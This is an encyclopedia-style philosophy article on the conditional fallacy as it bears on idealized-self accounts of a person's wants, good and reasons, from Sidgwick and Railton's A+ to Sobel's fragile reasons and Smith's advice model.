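# The conditional fallacy and idealized-self definitions of what a person wants

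## Defining what a person wants by what a better-informed self would want

A full-information account is a theory in moral philosophy of what a person really wants, what is good for them, or what they have reason to do. On such an account, the answer is whatever the person would want if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes. Henry Sidgwick set out a version in the nineteenth century, and John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed others in the twentieth. Critics argue that many of these theories commit the conditional fallacy, an error that concerns the imagined change in the person.

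An example by the English philosopher Bernard Williams shows why anyone would look beyond a person's current wants. In *Internal and external reasons* (1981), a man wants a gin and tonic and believes a bottle contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams asks whether the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it.

Williams finds it odd to say that the man who mistakes petrol for gin has a reason to drink it, and more natural to say that he only thinks he has one. Yet if the man does drink it, his wish for gin and his belief about the bottle explain what he did in just the way that reasons explain actions. One could therefore say that he has a reason after all. Williams declines to, because talk of reasons would then serve only to explain behaviour and would have nothing to do with whether the person is being rational. He holds instead that a want gives no reason for an action if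 the want depends on a false belief, or if the person wrongly believes that the action will serve the want. Both conditions apply to the drinker. He wants what is in this bottle only because he believes it is gin, and although his desire for gin does not depend on a false belief, drinking from the bottle will not satisfy it.

Ignorance can mislead a person as badly as false belief can. Williams allows that someone may have a reason without knowing it, so long as the unknown fact bears fairly closely on what he is doing. A failure of imagination can mislead too. Someone may want a thing to happen, then stop wanting it once he has a concrete sense of what it would be like.

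Three questions about the drinker are easy to confuse: what he really wants, what would be good for him, and what he has reason to do. Presumably he really wants gin, not the liquid in front of him. It would be good for him to leave the bottle alone, and he has reason to do so. "Reason" here means a normative reason, a consideration that counts in favour of an action whether or not it moves the person. His mistaken belief can explain his drinking without counting in favour of it. The answers fit together in this case, which makes the example convenient but a little misleading. A woman who knows everything relevant might still want to give most of her money to strangers, and might have reason to, though the gift does her no good at all.

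Philosophers have used idealized selves to define what a person really wants, what is good for her, and what she has reason to do. In accounts of real wants, a person's genuine desires are those she would keep or acquire once she had the facts. Most of the famous formulas concern a person's good. Accounts of reasons that use an idealized self belong to internalism, the view that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects in some specified way with what could motivate her. Internalists disagree about what that connection is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) lists several proposals: what the person would want with full information (Michael Smith), with a vivid awareness of everything relevant (Stephen Darwall), or if practically rational (Christine Korsgaard). Williams's own condition, in a later wording quoted in Sobel's *Explanation, Internalism,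 and Reasons for Action* (2001), is that the person could reach the conclusion to act "by a sound deliberative route from the motivations he already has".

All these accounts define a fact about the actual person by what would be true if that person were improved. The conditional fallacy is an objection to this structure, so it takes the same form whether the philosopher is defining real wants, a person's good or reasons.

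### The formulas, from Sidgwick to Railton

In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick starts from a view he finds in Hobbes, that a man's good is whatever he desires, and revises it step by step. In his example, a man wants champagne that he knows will disagree with him. The man foresees the bad effects but does not feel them in advance, so they do not reduce his desire as much as they should. Even apart from its effects, the thing desired may turn out to be "mere dust and ashes in the eating". And prudent people curb their desires for what they cannot get, such as fine weather or perfect health, without thinking those things any less good. Sidgwick concludes that the desirable is what a person would desire if he judged it attainable and had a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual, of what having it would be like.

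A person's good on the whole is harder to define than the goodness of a single object, because a choice can turn out exactly as expected and still have been a bad one. Sidgwick argues that a lack of later regret doesn't show that a choice was good, since some ways of living change what people desire. A man can live and die with the life of "a contented pig", regretting nothing, when he might have been something better. To avoid this problem, Sidgwick defines a man's future good on the whole as what he would *now* desire and seek if he accurately foresaw, and adequately realized in imagination, all the consequences of all the courses open to him. The man's later contentment is not meant to count, because the definition uses the desires he would have at the time of the choice, with every alternative in view.

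Sidgwick called this an "intelligible and admissible interpretation" of what people mean by their good, and observed that it involves only actual or hypothetical facts and no value judgment, but he did not quite endorse it. He thought it closer to common sense to treat the desire for one's own good as having authority, as something reason dictates, so he preferred to speak of what one would desire if one's desires were in harmony with reason.

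John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), adopted the formula without the reservation. He held that a person's real good is determined by the plan of life he would choose, from those that satisfy the principles of rational choice, with full awareness of the relevant facts and after careful thought about the consequences. Rawls distinguishes this objectively rational plan from a subjectively rational one, which is the best a person can do with the information he has. Someone whose subjectively rational plan turns out badly has missed his real good but is not at fault.

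In a 1979 passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive, or be produced by, careful "cognitive psychotherapy", which meant confronting the desire, clearly and repeatedly, with relevant information. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add that the person takes in this information while alert and in vivid detail. The information is limited to what the science of the person's own time could in principle supply, so Brandt's improved person is not omniscient. Brandt also meant people to use the test. In an example retold by Velleman (1988) in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Brandt advises a Harvard professor considering a job offer in Los Angeles to ask whether he would prefer the new post after cognitive psychotherapy.

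The standard notation, A and A+, comes from Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986). Railton argues that a person's present wants, which he calls subjective interests, are unfit to define the person's good because they so often reflect "ignorance, confusion, or lack of consideration". He therefore imagines an actual person, A, becoming A+, the same person made fully informed and rational, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of his own body and mind, his circumstances, his history and the laws of nature. The improvements that turn A into A+ are called the idealization.

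Formulas before Railton's also contain an A+, such as Sidgwick's man with perfect foresight, but Sidgwick asks what this man would himself desire. Railton asks what A+ would want his non-idealized self A to want, supposing he were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. As the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) points out, Railton designed this extra step to escape the conditional fallacy. In a companion paper from the same year as this account, quoted by Loeb (1995), Railton put the idea more briefly. He wrote that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want", or to pursue, if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and no errors in reasoning.

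Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. He is homesick and also dehydrated, which travellers often cannot detect from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows all this, and also knows how little Lonnie will enjoy drinking clear liquids and what will happen to him if he doesn't drink them. Lonnie-Plus would want to want clear liquids were he in Lonnie's place. For Railton, that is what it takes for clear liquids to be good for Lonnie. A second traveller, Tad, is in the same state but happens to want clear liquids. He drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Railton explains the difference by saying that Tad's wants matched his interests and Lonnie's did not.

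Railton qualifies this by saying that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make it true that he has an interest in clear liquids. The wants of Lonnie-Plus only reflect those facts. Railton compares this to a physicist's well-informed estimate of a rate of radioactive decay, where the real probability explains the estimate rather than the other way around. His theory may still depend on an imaginary person, though, since he uses the wants of A+ to pick out which facts matter.

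### Why idealize

This kind of definition is appealing partly because it fits people's own experience. As they learn more, their desires change, and Loeb observes that the later desire seems to be an improvement on the earlier one, brought about by the fuller information. The idealized self is the person who would result if this process were completed.

The deeper appeal of these accounts is that they allow a person to be wrong about what they value without giving someone else the authority to decide it. In the essay *On the limits of idealized values*, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot without consciousness. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about it in that way. On these accounts, what Alfred values depends on what he would care about if he knew the truth, not on his present feelings or anyone else's view of what he ought to value.

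Williams and Railton both accept uncomfortable consequences of their views. Williams discusses a Henry James story in which Owen Wingrave's family press him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, though he hates everything about military life. If no sound deliberation from his own motives would lead Owen to enlist, then on Williams's view he has no reason to, whatever his family says about honour. Railton accepts that some people may be so constituted that unattractive things are essential to their flourishing. If A+, the better-informed version of a person A, would want A to want such things, they are good for A. Railton would rather call them morally bad or aesthetically worthless than deny that they are good for A.

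These accounts also explain why a person should care about facts about her own good. Railton imagines someone who wants something and wonders whether it is really part of her good. She would worry less if she learned that, with full information, she would still want herself to want it, and more if she learned the opposite. Logic does not compel either reaction, and she might still want it after learning the opposite, but most people would count that discovery against acting on the desire. Rosati (1995), who groups the accounts of Sidgwick, Rawls, Brandt and Railton together as "Ideal Advisor" accounts, mentions that they are also attractive because they provide a standard for ranking whole lives that otherwise seem impossible to compare, even if nobody can apply it when choosing.

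It is less clear why a theorist may correct a person's facts but not their values. Critics asked Williams why, if one may add true beliefs, one may not also add prudence and morality. He answered that every rational deliberator already has a general interest in being correctly informed. Sobel objects that Williams gives no argument for this claim, though he demands one from anyone who claims that every rational deliberator is committed to morality. Sobel also argues that the claim would not be enough even if it were true. If all rational people wanted to look at great works of art, it would not follow that sound deliberation is deliberation done in front of a great painting. Sobel accepts that sound deliberation involves knowing the facts, but doubts that Williams has shown why. Some philosophers go further and would idealize people much less, or not at all.

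The approach has survived these objections. Zhuang (2025) still describes Railton's theory as possibly one of the most successful of its kind. Critics who speak of a conditional fallacy raise a problem that arises even if information is the right thing to add.

Making a person, A, fully informed and rational can change what they want. When it does, defining A's wants by those of the idealized self, A+, may give the wrong account of what A wants.

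## What the conditional fallacy is

The same problem arises for definitions that don't concern people or their wants. Philosophers often explain a property of a thing by what would happen to it in certain circumstances. In *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, Suikkanen calls the general form of such a conditional analysis the basic equation: X is F if and only if, and just because, X would be G if it were in circumstances C. The words "just because" add that what would happen in C explains why X is F. On one familiar account of colour, for instance, a thing is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers in standard conditions. Full-information accounts have this form too. C is the idealization that turns A into A+, G is A+'s wanting something, and F is that thing's being good for A, or being what A really wants or has reason to do.

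Mark Johnston's shy chameleon, which Suikkanen retells, is a counterexample to the account of redness. The chameleon is green while it sits unobserved on a leaf, but it turns red whenever ordinary people look at it. It would look red to normal observers in bright daylight, so the account implies that it is red even when it is unobserved and green. The observers would see its colour correctly, but it would have that colour only because they were looking.

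A defender can't dismiss the chameleon for being imaginary, because an account of what redness is has to cover possible animals as well as actual ones. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, likewise accepts invented cases against Williams's theory of reasons, because Williams meant his claim to hold necessarily.

### Shope's paper and Johnson's definition

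Robert Shope named the conditional fallacy in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978). He claimed that many philosophers of his day had committed it and that, surprisingly, nobody had yet described it clearly. He based his description on examples in the theory of knowledge from Roderick Chisholm, Roderick Firth, Gilbert Harman, Keith Lehrer, Norman Malcolm and Michael Slote.

Theories of knowledge risk the conditional fallacy when they appeal to what a person would be justified in believing if she thought about a matter or had fewer false beliefs. Suppose someone defines a warranted proposition as one that a person would be justified in believing if she considered it. Nora is reading a novel and not thinking about giraffes. If she considered the proposition "I am thinking about giraffes", she would be thinking about giraffes, and she would be justified in believing the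 proposition. The definition therefore implies that the proposition is warranted for her while she reads, although it is false and she has no grounds for it.

A definition of knowledge can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose knowledge is defined as true belief that a person would still be justified in holding if she replaced all her false beliefs with true ones. Hana wrongly believes that her train leaves at nine, and she knows that she believes this. After the replacement she would no longer believe it, so she would no longer be justified in thinking that she did. The definition therefore implies that Hana does not know that she believes her train leaves at nine.

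Shope argued that the fallacy also occurs in ethics, in certain accounts of prima facie obligations (obligations that hold unless something outweighs them), in Rawls's definition of "good", and in some versions of ideal-observer theory. Rawls's definition goes wrong if becoming fully aware of the relevant facts changes what is good for a person, as it might for someone whose good consists partly in finding things out. Southwood, in *Contractualism for Us As We Are*, cites Shope's closing pages when discussing a simple ideal-observer theory, on which a person ought to do whatever they would desire to do if fully informed and fully rational.

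Robertson points out that Shope did not discuss the theory that a person's reasons depend on their motives. Williams had not yet published his paper on internal reasons when Shope wrote. Robert Johnson took up the subject in *Internal Reasons and the Conditional Fallacy* (1999). Hyun's *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* (2015) quotes Johnson's definition of the fallacy as "overlooking, in various ways, dependencies" between the thing defined and the two halves of the conditional that defines it. In one of Johnson's examples, the thing defined is obviously present, but the conditional is false because its "if" part is somehow incompatible with its "then" part.

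Shope worked from particular philosophers' definitions, while Johnson's sentence covers any connection between F, C and G that the philosopher failed to notice. Robertson's restatement replaces "dependencies" with "tensions", which fits cases in which C excludes G better than cases in which C brings G about. The word "overlooking" leaves out a philosopher who notices that C changes the thing and accepts the resulting verdict. Her theory may still be bad, and critics usually still call the problem the conditional fallacy, because the counterexample is the same whether or not she foresaw it.

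### A test with three questions

Johnson's definition leaves open what sort of dependency to look for. For any proposed conditional analysis, it helps to ask three things.

1. Would bringing about C change whether X is F? Southwood considers an analysis of ability that he cites from G. E. Moore, on which a person is able to do something if and only if she would succeed if she chose to do it. Susan Wolf describes a woman whom someone attacks on a dark street and who is too frightened even to consider screaming. Had she chosen to scream, she would have screamed, but to make that choice she would have had to overcome her terror first. The analysis implies that she is able to scream, and it seems that she is not.
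2. Would C stop X from being G, even though X is F? Suppose that a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Someone packs a fragile cup in a box with a small airbag that inflates the instant anything hits the cup. The cup would not break if struck, and it is fragile all the same.
3. Would C make X be G, whether or not X is F? Someone fixes an explosive charge to a sturdy iron pot, and the lightest tap will set it off. The pot would break if struck, but it is not fragile.

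One case can fall under more than one of these headings. Looking at the chameleon changes its colour and so makes it look red. Full information rules out any desire for more information, because it leaves a person with nothing to find out, and it also seems to remove the reason to look for it. The definition is too narrow when C excludes G, since it leaves out things that are F, and too broad when C produces G. A change in F itself can lead to either error.

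A change in X is harmless if it makes no difference to F or to the connection between F and G. *The conditional fallacy* (Dever, Bonevac and Sosa 2006) presents a conditional account of a sleeping man's knowledge of French, on which for him to know French is for him to respond pertinently in French if anyone ever addresses him in it. Speaking to him may wake him, which is a considerable change, but it neither teaches him French nor makes him forget it, so his answer is good evidence of what he knew while asleep. The chameleon's case is different because the change affects the property in question.

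### How far the problem reaches

A short argument shows that the difficulty comes from the form of the definition, though examples like airbags and blushing reptiles can make it seem limited to unusual cases.

Suppose that the basic equation holds in every possible situation, as a definition should, and that someone brings about C. X is now in C, so what X would be in C is what X already is, and the equation implies that X is F if and only if X is G. In the original situation, before anyone brought about C, the equation implies that X is F if and only if X would be G in C. Since anything X would be in C includes being G if and only if it includes being F, X is F in the original situation if and only if X would be F in C.

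The conclusion does not mention G, so it holds whatever response the philosopher chooses for G. The definition can be true only if bringing about C never changes whether X is F, and a single possible case in which it does is enough to refute the definition. The argument's only assumption about conditionals is that when C already obtains, "if C obtained, X would be G" is true exactly when X is G.

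The basic equation therefore claims both that F and G go together in C and that bringing about C leaves F as it was. The shy chameleon is a problem only for the second claim, since it both is red and looks red in front of observers. The cup in the box is a counterexample to the first, because it can still be fragile and in one piece after someone strikes it.

Dever and colleagues also give a conditional account of solubility, on which a lump of sugar is soluble if it would dissolve wherever and whenever it was submerged. So both physical and mental properties have been given conditional accounts, and so has truth. Antirealists about truth typically define a true statement as one that rational enquirers would believe if they were suitably informed. *Antirealism and the Conditional Fallacy* describes the fallacy as a family of arguments, some of which seem to draw absurd conclusions from this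 definition, such as that a rational enquirer necessarily exists.

One argument for that conclusion starts with the statement that no rational enquirers exist. If a suitably informed enquirer considered it, she would not believe it, because she would know that she herself existed. By the definition, then, the statement is not true. The same reasoning applies to every possible situation, even a universe containing only rocks, so the definition implies that rational enquirers exist in all of them. *Antirealism and the Conditional Fallacy* uses formal models to work out which philosophical commitments the argument relies on. An antirealist may be able to give one of them up, perhaps the claim that the definition holds in every possible situation. Giving up that claim is unattractive for someone defining a person's good, since the definition was supposed to explain what a person's good is.

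### General repairs

Suikkanen divides the responses into those that try to fix the basic equation for every subject at once and those that fix it for one subject at a time. He gives Crispin Wright and David Lewis as examples of the first kind.

In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Wright replaced the basic equation with a "provisional equation" of the form "if C obtains, then X is F if and only if X is G". This still links F and G when C obtains, but no longer implies that bringing about C does not affect whether X is F. Applied to colour, it allows the chameleon to be green while nobody is looking, because C does not obtain then and the equation implies nothing about the animal's colour. When people look, the chameleon is red and looks red, as the equation requires.

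For most coloured things the loss is small. People have good independent grounds for thinking that a tomato does not change colour when someone looks at it. So they can work out the colour of a tomato in a closed cupboard from how it would look in daylight, even though the provisional equation alone implies nothing about a tomato there. Wright's equation does not help with the cup and the airbag, however, because C can obtain while the cup is fragile and unbroken, and the equation is then false.

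The repair does far more damage in a theory of a person's good. The provisional equation would be that if A is fully informed and rational, then something is good for A if and only if A wants it. No actual person is fully informed and rational, so the equation implies nothing about what is good for anybody. In particular, it gives no reason to think that Williams's drinker would be better off without the petrol. A full-information account was meant to correct people who are ignorant or confused, and the provisional equation does not apply to them.

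A theorist could add that becoming fully informed and rational does not change what is good for A, just as glancing at a tomato does not much change the tomato. But the critic denies this, because idealization changes a person greatly and removes the ignorance that gives some things their value for her. The added claim may be true of some goods, such as clear liquids for Railton's dehydrated traveller, who needs them whatever he knows. To find out which goods those are, we would need to tell what is good for the actual traveller without relying on the equation.

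Lewis's repair was for dispositions that vanish when someone tests for them. Suppose a device would harden a fragile glass the moment anything struck it, before the glass could break. The glass is fragile now, yet it would not break if struck. In Suikkanen's summary, Lewis's 1997 work makes the analysis more careful about times and adds the disposition's "causal basis", meaning whatever it is about the glass that makes it liable to break. This basis must stay the same in the imagined test. If someone struck the glass and its internal structure did not change in the meantime, it would break, so it counts as fragile.

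The same move handles the chameleon rather well. If we hold fixed whatever in its skin makes it green now and let people look, it will look green to them. With people it is harder to know what to hold fixed. If the theorist holds fixed everything that shapes A's present wants, including A's mistakes, then supplying information changes nothing and the drinker still wants what is in the bottle. If she holds fixed only the features of A that determine A's good, she has to say which features those are, and that was the question the account was supposed to answer. Railton may be in a better position than most, because he already traces Lonnie's good to facts about Lonnie. But then those facts already explain much of what the imagined person was meant to explain.

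These difficulties explain why most of the discussion about people has been about local repairs. The best known is Michael Smith's, which asks what the improved person would want the actual person to do. On this version, a squash player who hits opponents when he loses can have a reason to skip the handshake. Suikkanen observes that this repair cannot save the account of redness, because there are no fully rational chameleons to advise the ordinary ones.

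### Two different complaints

People who object to idealized selves often have something other than the conditional fallacy in mind, and the fallacy is easier to assess separately. One other objection is that the theorist has chosen the wrong idealization, as when Sobel asks Williams why we should correct a person's factual beliefs but leave their values alone. A bad choice of C can give wrong answers without changing the thing being judged. If someone defined redness by how things look under an orange sodium street lamp, many red things would not count as red, though the lamp does not change their colour. Using daylight instead would fix that problem. It would not fix the chameleon's case, where the account of redness fails even though everyone agrees that daylight and normal eyesight are the right conditions.

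A theorist may respond to the conditional fallacy by changing C. A smaller idealization makes fewer changes that could cause trouble. But it remains open to counterexamples unless it never changes what is good for the person, and if it is too small, the theorist can't use it to correct the drinker.

The other complaint is that nobody can find out what a fully informed version of a person would want. That may well be true, and it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to use the definition as a guide, as Brandt did when he advised the professor with the job offer, but it does not show that the definition is false. A pebble on a planet in another galaxy may be grey even if nobody ever sees it, because it would look grey to anyone who did. With the chameleon, everyone knows how it would look to observers, but the account of its colour is still wrong. Similarly, knowing everything A+ wants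 for herself would not protect a full-information account from the conditional fallacy, since those could be the wants of someone whose good had changed.

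## How idealizing a person changes what that person wants

The simplest way to use an idealized self is to copy it. On the example model, a person A has a reason to do something if and only if A's idealized self, A+, would want to do it in A+'s own situation. Sobel attributes views of this kind to Sidgwick, Brandt and Williams. Robertson calls the view "naïve subjectivism" and denies that Williams held it, because Williams's deliberator needs to know only the facts that bear on the act in question.

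Like other conditional analyses, this one can be too narrow or too broad. It is too narrow if A has a reason to do something that A+ does not want to do (a missing want). It is too broad if A+ wants to do something that A has no reason to do (a spurious want). Williams gave a necessary but not a sufficient condition for having a reason, so only missing wants could refute him.

### Wants that the idealization removes

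Sobel imagines a food with a unique taste. Everyone who tries it is glad they did but never wants it again. Suppose Tomas has never eaten it. He has a reason to try it, since he would be glad he did. Tomas+ is fully informed, so he already knows how it tastes and doesn't want to eat it. On the example model, Tomas therefore has no reason to try it.

Tomas+ already has what the tasting would have given Tomas, so he no longer has a reason to want it and isn't making a mistake by not wanting it.

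The result depends on counting the taste as part of full information. If Tomas+ had only read that people are glad to have eaten the food, he would want to try it, and the example model would give the right answer. But Sidgwick and Railton can't easily leave the taste out, because both require vivid imagination as well as knowledge. That requirement corrects people like Sidgwick's champagne drinker, but it also removes Tomas's reason to try the food.

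*Ideal Self In Non-Ideal Circumstances* (Sušnik 2017) retells a case from Robert Johnson's 1999 paper on the conditional fallacy. A man wakes up one morning believing that he is James Bond, so he has a reason to seek medical attention. His idealized self has no false beliefs, so he does not think he is James Bond and does not want to see a doctor. Sušnik also discusses a man who keeps making logical mistakes and is offered a logic course. His idealized self never makes such mistakes and would have no interest in the course.

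Sušnik explains why we can't solve this problem by imagining A+ in exactly A's circumstances. If it is essential to those circumstances that A is not ideal, then A+ cannot be in them without either changing them or ceasing to be ideal. If we put the sane man in the deluded man's place and he stays sane, nobody in that place needs a doctor. If he becomes deluded, he wants what A wants, which is to carry on being James Bond.

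In these cases the reason disappears together with the want, but a want can also disappear while the reason stays. Hyun gives one case of each kind and uses both against the philosopher Kate Manne's account, on which a person has a reason to do something only if she would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal advisor had reasoned with her. Ms. Introvert gets lonely if she goes too long without talking to anyone, but a single conversation exhausts her for weeks. She is lonely now and has an excellent reason to call an old friend who is in town. After talking to the ideal advisor, she would have had enough company, so she would no longer want or need to call the friend.

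Mrs. Prideful cannot stand the thought that anyone is more rational than she is. Talking to someone far more rational would depress her so much that she would lose all her ordinary cares. She is hungry, so she has a reason to eat. After talking to her ideal advisor she wouldn't want to eat, but she would presumably still have that reason, because her body would need food just as much as before. She is like the fragile cup with the airbag, while Ms. Introvert is more like the chameleon. The example model faces the same problem if a person would become too dejected to want anything after learning every fact about her life.

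### Fragile and superfragile reasons

Sobel calls A's reason to do something fragile if and only if A has it but A+ lacks it. Tomas's reason to try the food is fragile, and so is the deluded man's reason to seek medical attention. Mrs. Prideful's reason to eat is not fragile if hunger still gives her a reason once she has stopped caring about it. So A+ may lack a want even when A's matching reason is not fragile.

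A reason for an act is superfragile if the person lacks that reason at every vantage point from which he could appreciate how the act furthers something he actually cares about. Sobel also describes superfragile reasons as ones "that one cannot have and be motivated by simultaneously". Every superfragile reason is fragile, because A+ is fully informed and can appreciate what the act would do for A, and so must lack the reason. But a reason can be fragile without being superfragile.

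Sobel suggests that the singular taste might be a superfragile reason, because considering the taste itself could never motivate anyone to try the food. Robertson answers that Tomas has a reason because the food has a singular taste he has never experienced, not because of the taste itself. He could know this before eating the food. A friend could tell him, and he could order the dish because of what she said. He would then have the reason and act on it, so it is fragile but not superfragile.

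One could change the example so that nobody can know that the taste is singular without tasting it. Robertson objects that a philosopher can't simply stipulate what is possible. She finds another example more tempting. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested to her that perhaps only someone who has raised a child can see that raising a child is valuable. She sympathizes with this idea but thinks it is not strictly true.

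The man who thinks he is James Bond seems a better candidate for having a superfragile reason. While he is sure he is Bond, he can't see that he needs a doctor, and by the time he sees it he may no longer need one. But delusions can fade gradually. If his wife persuades him that something is wrong and the conviction keeps coming back, he is ill, knows it, and can go to the doctor for that reason. His reason is superfragile only if he can't pass through such a stage. Superfragile reasons may well be rare, and there may be none, but ordinary fragile reasons are enough to refute the example model. The model considers only A+, who is fully informed and so is never in the position of someone who has heard about the food but not tasted it.

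Sobel suspects that fragile reasons are common. He thinks they are likely whenever A has a reason partly because he is badly placed to work out what his reasons are. He also argues that turning A into A+ takes extreme changes, so their reasons should often differ. In a passage that Murphy quotes, Sobel claims that the limitations removed by idealization "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

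The point about extreme changes gives weaker support than it seems to. It suggests that A and A+ often have different reasons, but some of the differences will be reasons that A+ has and A lacks. A+ also keeps many of A's reasons, such as the dehydrated traveller's reason to drink clear liquids.

The point about being badly placed is more convincing. People ask for directions, get second opinions, write shopping lists and check their sums because they know little, forget things and make mistakes. A+ doesn't need to do any of this. Such reasons are everywhere in ordinary life, so Sobel is probably right that fragile reasons are common. Most of them are reasons to make up for some limitation, but Tomas's is not, since never having tasted a particular food is hardly a defect.

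Sobel adds that claims about what a person has reason to do are much more likely to be fragile than claims about what it is rational to do. Being rational means making good use of the information one has or could reasonably be expected to get. Tomas is not irrational if he walks past a restaurant that serves a dish he has never heard of, but if he tries it years later, he can truthfully say that he had a reason to try it all along. A theorist who allows for such reasons needs someone better informed than Tomas to detect them. On the example model that person is Tomas+, who no longer has the reason.

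### Wants that the idealization creates

Sobel takes an example of the opposite error from the philosopher James Griffin. Suppose Greta cannot tell an expensive, complex wine from a cheap one, but Greta+, being fully informed, has a refined palate and greatly prefers the expensive wine. On the example model, Greta then has a reason to choose the expensive wine too, but it is hard to believe that this wine is much better for her when both taste the same to her. Greta+'s want is a misleading guide to what Greta should drink.

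Greta+ is also thinking clearly. She has a reason to choose the expensive wine, because she would enjoy it more. Idealization has given her a reason that Greta lacks, whereas it took away a reason that Tomas has. Sobel mentions that there will be reasons like Greta+'s but gives them no name.

The example assumes that Greta+ prefers the expensive wine only for its taste. If she preferred it because she knew that the cheap one would give Greta a headache, her preference would be useful guidance for Greta. Greta+ also knows that the two wines taste the same to Greta. On the example model, that knowledge makes no difference, because what matters is what Greta+ would want in her own situation, where the wines taste different to her.

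Greta may have a reason to train her palate, if she would enjoy the training or its results. That would be a reason to go to wine tastings, but not to pay for the expensive bottle tonight.

### Acts that turn out differently for A+

The results of an act often depend on who performs it. On the example model, we ask whether A+, A's idealized self, would want to perform an act, but A is the one who would have to live with the result. If the idealization gives A+ an ability that A lacks, the act may go well for A+ and badly for A. A+ will then want to perform an act that A has no reason to perform, and may not want to do what A ought to do instead. For example, the squash player would hit his opponent if he went to shake hands, but his idealized self can control his temper and so would want to shake hands.

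A chess game can show both errors. Ines is playing in a club tournament and could sacrifice her queen. The sacrifice wins by force if she finds the next dozen moves, and it loses if she misses one. Ines+, her idealized self with unlimited powers of thought, would want to play it. Ines herself would go wrong by the fourth move, so she has a reason to make a quiet defensive move that Ines+ would find pointless. Defining what Ines wants as what Ines+ would want therefore gives her a spurious want to sacrifice the queen and leaves out her want to defend.

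Ines and Ines+ both want to win and differ only in what they can do to win, while Greta and Greta+ differ in what they enjoy. The example model fails in both cases, but the difference between the cases matters when someone tries to defend the model.

Idealizing a person gives her full information and rationality, which make her better at calculating and planning, and perhaps at controlling herself, but not stronger or taller. Knowledge alone can also change what an act leads to. Suppose a sugar pill relieves a man's headaches only because he believes it is a painkiller. He has a reason to take it, but his idealized self would not, because he would know what is in the pill and it would do nothing for him.

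### Whether only the means have changed

Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, defended the example model and argued that it could quite easily accommodate Michael Smith's criticisms. A natural defence is that idealization changes only what people want as a means to something else. The deluded man needs a doctor because he needs a sound mind. His idealized self doesn't want to see a doctor, but he still wants a sound mind, which he already has.

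Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, distinguishes motivated from unmotivated desires, which makes this reply more precise. A motivated desire depends rationally on other desires. Someone who wants to catch the number 5 bus because it goes to the beach should lose that desire on learning that it goes somewhere else. Her desire to be at the beach may be unmotivated, for instance if she simply woke up with it. Tubert uses the distinction to decide which of A's desires an idealized advisor should take as given. A defender of the example model could use it to say that the idealization removes only motivated desires. On this proposal, A has a reason to do whatever would serve, in A's own situation, an unmotivated desire that A+ has.

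The proposal works for many of the cases. The deluded man should see a doctor, and the man who reasons badly has a reason to take the logic course if he and his idealized self both want to think clearly. Ines should defend, because that gives her the better chance of winning. Ms. Introvert should call her friend, since she would not want to be lonely even after the advisor had cured her loneliness. The proposal even handles the wine case, provided that Greta+ wants the expensive bottle only because she wants an enjoyable drink, which Greta can get from the cheap one.

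It gets these answers by giving up the example model, however. The theorist now asks which acts would serve certain desires, given A's circumstances and abilities, rather than what A+ would want to do. This is closer to Williams's early and admittedly rough formulation, on which a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve some motive of his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "State views" for theories that require such a desire but do not require that the person would be moved to act.

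Even in this form, the proposal does not cover every case. Mrs. Prideful loses all her ordinary cares, so there may be no underlying desire left to explain why she should eat. Tomas's case depends on what he wants. If he wants to have tried everything worth trying once, Tomas+ may share that desire, and the proposal gives Tomas a reason to order the dish. But Tomas may simply like being surprised. Nothing can surprise Tomas+, so he may no longer want surprises, and Tomas did not want them for the sake of anything else that Tomas+ might still want. The same problem arises for someone who wants to find something out for its own sake.

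The wine example also becomes a problem again if Greta+ has come to value complexity in wine for its own sake. That desire is unmotivated, and if buying the expensive bottle would serve it, the proposal implies that Greta has a reason to buy a wine whose complexity she cannot taste. The defender could count only the unmotivated desires that A already has. That would solve the wine problem but rule out some of the discoveries that made full information attractive. A woman who has never heard music might come to love it for its own sake, but the restricted proposal implies that she has no reason to go to a concert unless going would serve something she already wants.

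## The advice model and the cases it repairs

In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson described a player who suffers a humiliating defeat at squash and is so angry that he wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Michael Smith later turned the example into an argument against the example model. The player's idealized self is calm, so he would want to walk over and shake his opponent's hand. On the example model, the actual player therefore has a reason to walk over. But he is still furious, and if he walked over he could not stop himself from hitting his opponent. Smith concludes that the player should keep away.

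Smith's remedy is to treat the idealized self as an advisor. On the advice model, a person A has a reason to do what A's idealized self, A+, would want A to do in A's actual situation. The calm player knows how angry the actual player is and what will happen if he goes near his opponent, so he wants the actual player to leave the court and cool down. Philip Pettit and Smith, in a later paper that Tubert discusses, claim that the player has "no reason at all" to go over and shake hands. Someone who thinks good manners still give him some reason to do so can make the weaker claim that he has more reason to leave than to walk over. The example model conflicts with this claim too, because the calm player has no wish to leave without shaking hands.

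The angry player may have all the facts, so the case works only if idealization removes anger as well as ignorance. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, reports that Smith faulted Williams on this point. On Smith's reading, Williams requires a fully rational person to have no false beliefs, to have all the relevant true ones and to deliberate correctly. These conditions don't clearly rule out blind anger, unless correct deliberation includes keeping one's temper. If A+ were still angry, he might want to hit his opponent, and on the example model the actual player would then have a reason to do that.

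### One want, two worlds

The two models differ in what A+'s want is about.

| | A has a reason to do something if and only if | The want concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Example model | A+ would want to do it in A+'s own situation | the world where A+ exists |
| Advice model | A+ would want A to do it in A's actual situation | the world where A exists |

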